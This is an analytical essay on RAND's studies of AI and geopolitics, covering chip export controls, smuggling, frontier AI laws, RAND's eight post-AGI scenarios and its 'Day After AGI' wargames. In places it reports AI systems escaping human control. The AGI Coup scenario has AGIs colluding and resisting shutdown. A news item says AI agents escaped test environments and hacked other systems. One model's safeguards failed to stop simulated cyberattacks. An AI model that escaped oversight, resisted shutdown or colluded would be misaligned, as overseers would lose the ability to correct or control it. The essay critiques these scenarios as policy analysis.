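American policy on chips has changed direction several times since the first controls of October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and that the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened the controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption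 that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China with case-by-case review. (BIS is the department's Bureau of Industry and Security.)

In November it tightened them again. Chinese companies had been using American chips in foreign data centers over the internet, without having to import them. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a Chinese company with computing power above a set threshold. The threshold is 12 million units of a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes, equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule also requires licenses for most sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials fear that buyers will pass the chips on.

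Early signs suggest that the chokepoint is real. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). A rival, Z.ai, may have to delay its next flagship model into 2027. The same sources attribute Z.ai's troubles partly to American companies' better defenses against distillation, so access to American models may be a second, smaller chokepoint. These accounts are anonymous and the delays have mostly not happened yet, but companies with an easy alternative to American chips would have little reason to expect such delays.

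### Smuggling, cheap training and open weights

Smuggling is the most direct way around the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing. Court cases and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Trade records also suggest that the traffic is large. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Chip controls can still succeed by making computing scarcer and more expensive, whereas a nuclear regime that lost track of a third of a country's uranium would be a failure.

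More efficient training lets China do more with the chips it has. DeepSeek said the final training run of V3, the model underneath R1, cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. It trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American controls. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which according to Gul it trained entirely on Chinese chips. But American companies can apply the same efficient methods to many more chips. IFP, a think tank that warns against selling China better chips, calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if it banned all exports and stopped smuggling. That is a best case for the controls, and the actual situation is far from it, according to Epoch's figures.

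Open-weight models are a harder problem, because a government cannot recall a file that people have already copied. The largest ones still need several powerful chips to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. That is more than the memory of a standard server with eight H200 chips, but a midsized company or a well-funded criminal group could obtain two such servers. The British and American testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and in one of ten attempts it completed the whole attack on the simulated network. They published this on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, and neither government could stop a Chinese company from releasing them.

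The paper was therefore wrong to treat computing power as widely available. It was on firmer ground in warning that hardware controls would "not be enough to mitigate harms in the long run", because chip controls limit who can train the best models, and how soon, much more than they limit who can use last year's models.

### New laws on advanced AI

Pavel and colleagues expected technology to keep outpacing traditional regulation. They blamed uncompetitive government salaries, slow policymaking, and confusion about whether and how to regulate AI. They also thought AI's rapid progress and spread would make multilateral rules difficult.

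The European Union and three American states have since passed laws that apply to the most advanced models. The table is based on The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026), The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Start | Main provisions |
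|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | The European Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Public safety frameworks, protection for whistleblowers, reports of serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Public safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
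| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The dates mostly support the prediction. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained these powers more than five years later. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations, because the original proposal barely covered such models. The powers also arrived after some of the problems they could address. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such tests.

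The EU's law is much stronger than the state laws. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue, compared with the EU's 3 percent. The state laws mainly require companies to document their practices and report problems. Unlike the EU's law, they do not let officials block a model.

Governments have become better at understanding AI, which Pavel and colleagues did not expect. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 performed about as well as American models that were two months old, but on CAISI's broader set it was closer to eight months behind. An agency that can correct a developer's account of its own model is no longer simply trying to keep up with developers, though it still depends on others to act on its results.

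### Which advice governments took

The paper mainly advised concentrating on resilience, or limiting the damage AI can do, because policies that only deny access to it would fail. Pavel and colleagues gave priority to biosecurity, cybersecurity, stronger democratic institutions and emergency planning. The US government has put more visible effort into denying access, through its chip controls. It has also weakened one of the agencies the paper suggested expanding, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which lost about a third of its staff in the first half of 2025.

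Of the paper's suggestions for regulation, requirements for assessing AI have fared best. Illinois's audits and the Commission's power to evaluate models are both close to what Pavel and colleagues proposed, although nothing shows that lawmakers got the idea from RAND. The AI Diffusion Rule partly matched their suggestion to control the spread of highly capable models, since it included export controls on the weights of some advanced models. But it exempted open-weight models, the Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the controls.

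Governments have made little progress on uniform liability rules, which would settle when a developer must pay for harm its AI causes. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. California and New York can fine companies that fail to make required disclosures, but these fines do not compensate people harmed by AI.

Public research funding was already under way. Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, which began in January 2024 and gives academics computing time and data sets. The pilot provides part of the public data and university support that Pavel and colleagues wanted, but on a scale far below private spending.

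"AI and Geopolitics" also recommended that governments work with leading companies on forecasts, wargames and plans for AI disasters. RAND took up part of this itself in its Day After AGI exercises, where participants face an AI crisis and work through a response with a simulated national security advisor (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). In August 2026, CNAS was still urging American policymakers to hold a scenario exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

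The choice between denial and resilience is less stark than Pavel and colleagues suggested. Chip controls may delay a dangerous capability by months, which helps if hospitals, power companies and software makers use the time to fix their defenses. The delay alone is not enough, because many real organizations are not much better protected than the simulated network K3 attacked, which had no active defenders.

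## The 2025 report's eight futures after artificial general intelligence

### The link to the 2023 paper

The 2025 report (RR-A3034-2) is the second publication of the RAND project that produced the 2023 paper (PE-A3034-1), and the two share four authors. The 2025 reference list omits the 2023 paper, but two of the interview questions restate its company-led and government takeover scenarios. The 2023 paper presented these scenarios as futures in themselves, whereas the 2025 interviewers used them as starting points and asked experts where each would lead.

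Pavel and colleagues do not say in either publication whether the two rounds of interviews included any of the same people. If they did, the studies may agree in places only because those people gave the same opinion twice.

### How RAND chose the futures

Pavel and colleagues started with academic research on AI and geopolitics, but found little theory, so they added statements by companies, journalists and technologists. They drafted several futures, held 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers, and then revised the drafts. Interviewers had a fixed list of questions but let the conversation move beyond it. The interviews lasted about an hour and were confidential, so the experts remain anonymous, but RAND disclosed how many there were and what it asked them. The 2025 report was also peer reviewed.

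The draft futures differed a lot from the final eight. The interview script sorts five outcomes by whether governance "wins" or "loses". If governance wins, the result is either a New Renaissance of human-led discovery or a Corked Bottle, where fear of the risks stops development. If it loses, AI itself dominates, or one country or alliance does, or nonstate actors create a "neomedieval" world of weak states. Interviewers asked which outcome was most likely and which was best. The published summary describes themes that "many" or "virtually all" experts raised, but it doesn't report how many experts gave each answer to either question.

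The experts repeatedly discussed how many actors would be able to build AGI, and this number became the new way of sorting the futures. Many thought a world with few AGI systems would be easier to govern, while a world with many would put the technology in untrustworthy hands. They agreed that the United States led in 2025, and nearly all placed China second, with many skilled developers, several large companies and strong state support. This is a higher rating than China received in the 2023 paper. They disagreed about whether to pool development in one international body, modeled on the European physics laboratory CERN, or to seek a permanent American lead with trusted partners. Nearly all worried that society would cope badly even with an AGI that did what its developers intended.

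Pavel and colleagues chose futures for their large consequences rather than their likelihood. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned that planners "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". His warning is a good reason to study strange futures, but choosing this way leaves out a less dramatic one, in which AGI arrives slowly and the balance of power hardly changes.

### The two axes and the eight futures

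One axis is the degree of centralization. At one end, a single actor or a small coalition develops AGI, and at the other, many actors can. High costs, export controls, and rules about who may do AI research all favor centralization. A cheaper training method could quickly decentralize development, as could developers who publish their models. Pavel and colleagues chose this axis partly because governments can influence it.

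The other axis is the outcome for power, with four possibilities: the United States gains, its adversaries gain, both lose, or development stops. Gains and losses are relative to each side's position before AGI. Pavel and colleagues also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries gain proportionally at the expense of everyone else. They merged it with the first two because they think such gains tend to favor one side.

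Combining the axes gives eight futures, and the report provides a short story for each and discusses its assumptions. The last column lists the assumption that seems to matter most in each future.

| Scenario | Development | Outcome | Assumption it turns on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Decentralized | United States gains | Being ahead in AI brings power, and allies cooperate to keep chips from rivals |
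| Cold War 2 | Decentralized | Adversaries gain | AGI stays so expensive that the United States and China crowd out everyone else |
| The Wild Frontier | Decentralized | Both lose | AGI is cheap and easy to build |
| The Corked Bottle | Decentralized | Development stops | A serious accident comes early enough to produce a treaty |
| The New '90s | Centralized | United States gains | AI favors attackers, and the United States needs little foreign help to build it |
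| Authoritarian Advantage | Centralized | China gains | AGI suits authoritarian government better than democracy |
| The AGI Coup | Centralized | Both lose | AGI systems escape human control and work together |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | Centralized | Development stops | China fears permanent decline and can stop a rival by controlling key parts of the supply chain |

### Two ways for the United States to gain

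The United States ends up stronger in both Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads and The New '90s, but for different reasons. In the coalition scenario, AI helps attackers and defenders about equally. Companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan build AGI without upsetting the military balance. Widespread use of AI makes society safer because defending against cyberattacks becomes cheaper. The US government can therefore leave development largely to private firms and focus on keeping chips and data from its rivals, who have AGI but cannot make full use of it.

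In The New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them. Every new owner of AGI is a potential attacker, so the US government takes direct control of development and decides against spreading the technology widely.

American self-reliance also weakens the allies' position. In the coalition scenario, the United States cannot deny China chips by itself, because the supply chain runs through several friendly countries. Those countries can bargain, and a quarrel among them could ruin the plan. In The New '90s, foreign developers trail the United States by more than a year in building AGI and by several years in using it. The United States depends much less on other countries and decides who gets access, so its allies are closer to customers than partners.

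Self-reliance is the harder assumption to believe, since Taiwan makes the most advanced chips with Dutch machines. The New '90s includes a large increase in chip production but no explanation of how the United States replaces this supply chain. It's also unclear how tightly the government controls AI, since companies "small and large" develop AGI in the new data centers, which sounds like the diffusion the government decided against.

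The coalition scenario also assumes that a lead in AGI is worth a lot, which is doubtful. Pavel and colleagues admit that a country close behind might get most of the benefits. CNAS adds that AGI would give a country power only if it did particular valuable jobs more cost-effectively than the alternatives.

The New '90s and Mushroom Cloud Computing start from nearly the same position, with the United States ahead and China cut off from advanced chips. China is too weak to respond in The New '90s, but in Mushroom Cloud Computing it fears economic strangulation and might threaten Taiwan before the gap becomes permanent. The same American policy could lead to either future, depending on when China concludes that it is losing and what it thinks it can still do. Pavel and colleagues conclude that investment in American leadership is a sound foundation because it helps in several of the favorable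 futures, but they do not weigh that benefit against the risk that it may make one of the worst futures more likely.

### What changed from 2023

The 2025 report's Wild Frontier scenario depicts the diffuse world that the 2023 paper described in its findings but not in its scenarios. Export controls fail, other manufacturers learn to make advanced chips, and models spread through open release, theft or cheap training. Criminals, companies and political radicals all get AGI about as good as the US government's. Some reckless developers then train superintelligence. No single attack defeats the United States, but many simultaneous disruptions leave it short of resources.

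Pavel and colleagues compare the Wild Frontier scenario to American fears in the 1960s, after China's first nuclear test, that many more countries would build the bomb. Most of those countries never did, partly because governments could control nuclear material, so the comparison fits the fears better than the outcome. The scenario is also darker than the 2023 paper, which predicted that humanity would "muddle through" a mix of good and terrible uses. Cheap AGI would help defenders too, as it does in the coalition scenario, so the pessimism is justified only if attackers benefit more or defenders react too slowly.

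In the 2023 paper, Pavel and colleagues remarked only briefly that AI could itself be a geopolitical actor, with motives unlike those of governments or companies. The 2025 report develops this idea into a full scenario, The AGI Coup. A few companies race to build AGI and use it to speed up their own research, until their systems are clearly superhuman. Armed forces adopt the systems too, because anyone cautious falls behind. The safeguards are hasty and inadequate. The AGIs coordinate, pursue their own goals and become so essential that people cannot switch them off, even after noticing that they are misbehaving.

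The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this scenario. Pavel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems learned goals their developers did not intend, and theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agents would seek power. They also point to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine even when their job is to check it. Their only evidence for collusion is early research suggesting that language models could coordinate secretly. They offer no mechanism for the coup itself and say they did not try to identify one. They also mention a route they call highly speculative, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI for efficiency. This route seems easier to believe than the coup because it needs no secret coordination or sudden seizure of power.

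In the 2023 paper's Chinese Surprise, China succeeded through a breakthrough that nobody expected, whereas in the 2025 report's Authoritarian Advantage it benefits because AGI suits its form of government. Automated surveillance lets the state repress dissidents precisely, and robots replace low-skilled workers. China sells similar systems to governments in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Meanwhile, the United States struggles with unemployment, disinformation and unrest, and its protectionist policies slow growth and annoy its allies. The scenario develops the 2023 paper's judgement that China might do better at using AI than at inventing it.

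AGI could also give dictators more honest advice. Their subordinates often tell them what they want to hear, and an adviser with no career or family to protect might not. Pavel and colleagues describe AGI as inherently loyal and presumably truthful, which is hard to reconcile with The AGI Coup, where it is neither. A government that trains its models to repeat the official line may also get advice that flatters its leaders. AGI may favor autocracy, but the argument that it would improve surveillance is much stronger than the argument that it would improve advice.

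### Problems with the framework

Pavel and colleagues concede that their axes are not independent. Centralization affects who gains power, but governments' decisions about power, such as export controls, also affect centralization. A fall in training costs could change both at once.

They also call centralization perhaps the most crucial factor in AGI development, but the grid cannot show this. Every type of outcome appears in both the centralized and decentralized rows, so a planner cannot tell who wins from centralization alone. Who wins depends mostly on the other assumptions, especially whether AI favors attackers, how much it costs and whether people can control it.

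The decentralized row is also very broad. It includes both Cold War 2, where only two countries matter, and The Wild Frontier, where even individuals might build AGI. Some placements in the centralized row are doubtful. The AGI Coup involves several competing companies. In Authoritarian Advantage, China leads in commercial and social use, but nothing indicates that it alone develops the technology.

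The report classifies Cold War 2 as a future that empowers US adversaries, although it ends in rough parity. This is defensible under the report's definition, because the United States loses the clear economic and military edge it had before AGI. But the discarded fifth outcome, in which both powers rise above everyone else, would describe the scenario better, because both countries build AGI and each tries to make other nations dependent on its version.

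The two futures in which AGI development halts fit their definitions less well. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident leads to a treaty that limits development and lets inspectors monitor data centers. The United States and China sign it but secretly continue development. Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be safer if neither cheated. The treaty slows AGI and keeps it from nonstate actors, so the scenario is useful for thinking about arms control. But it does not match the formal definition of the outcome, in which development halts and "has no impact on geopolitics".

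The scenario "Mushroom Cloud Computing" never shows development stopping. It ends with China perhaps threatening Taiwan and warns that a conflict could spiral out of control. No data centers or chip factories are destroyed in the text, though a war could destroy them. The historical comparisons are also uneven. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor resembles the scenario because the weaker side struck first, and it failed to cripple American industry. The other cited examples, the 2003 invasion of Iraq and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program, were attacks on weaker countries.

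Rivals may also not know who is ahead. CNAS suggests that AGI might emerge gradually, with no observable moment of arrival. That would make a treaty harder to verify. It could make a preventive attack less likely, because leaders see no deadline, or more likely, because they assume the worst. Pavel and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, observing that beliefs about AGI's value could cause a conflict regardless of what it can actually do.

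The report's general reply to such objections is that its scenarios are illustrative. It does not claim to cover every future, and it describes the halted scenarios as examples of how development might be stopped. It also acknowledges that some assumptions could prove false, and that because the interviews were mainly with AI experts, the scenarios may overemphasize technical matters and reproduce those experts' blind spots. This answers the complaint about missing futures, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about placement, since a planner who reads only the grid would conclude that two of the eight stories show AGI development ending.

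### What foreign policy experts expect

Foreign policy experts are sharply divided about how centralized AI development will be. In CFR's July 2026 survey, *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, more than 350 respondents rated their expectations for 2035 on a scale from zero to 100. About 46 percent expected the ability to build frontier models to remain concentrated in two or three actors, while 54 percent expected it to spread to dozens of states and nonstate actors. Only 10 percent chose a score between 40 and 60.

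The near-even split supports RAND's decision to plan for both possibilities, but the two studies define concentration differently. RAND classifies Cold War 2, which has two dominant countries, as decentralized, though it would count as concentrated under CFR's definition. CFR suggests that some of the disagreement among its respondents may likewise come from different ideas of what diffusion means. Another possible reason is disagreement about whether models will keep improving as developers make them larger.

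The survey also covered governance, which RAND had used as an axis for sorting its draft futures but later dropped. More than 80 percent of respondents gave the coherence of AI governance in 2035 a score below 50. Yet more than 70 percent thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent. The Corked Bottle begins with an accident that has this effect.

### From written futures to played exercises

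In spring 2025, a few months before it published the eight futures, RAND began using its Day After AGI exercises to study what officials would do in such a future, which a written description cannot show. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that AGI's effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with mainly through laws made in advance. They expect American policy to develop through crises, and use the exercises to find out what officials would wish they had prepared.

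Each game lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president, and face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The crisis changes halfway through, usually for the worse. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations so far. Their subjects now go well beyond rivalry between states. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), 119 participants responded to a simulated pandemic that began with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic and social disruption.

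The Robot Insurgency game begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread around the world, and are taking over factories. RAND ran this game four times with 50 participants: 33 analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 current or former government officials.

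In every run, the players' response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deploy forces quickly to prevent a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks before the AI spread. Smith and colleagues report that players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

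This finding connects two futures that are separate in the 2025 grid. The first days of an AGI coup could look like a Chinese attack, and a government that guessed wrong could start a war with China, the country whose help it needed most. The finding comes from only four games, and the scenario was designed to make the culprit uncertain, so it is weak evidence of how often such confusion would occur. Players also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating possibly compromised data centers, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.
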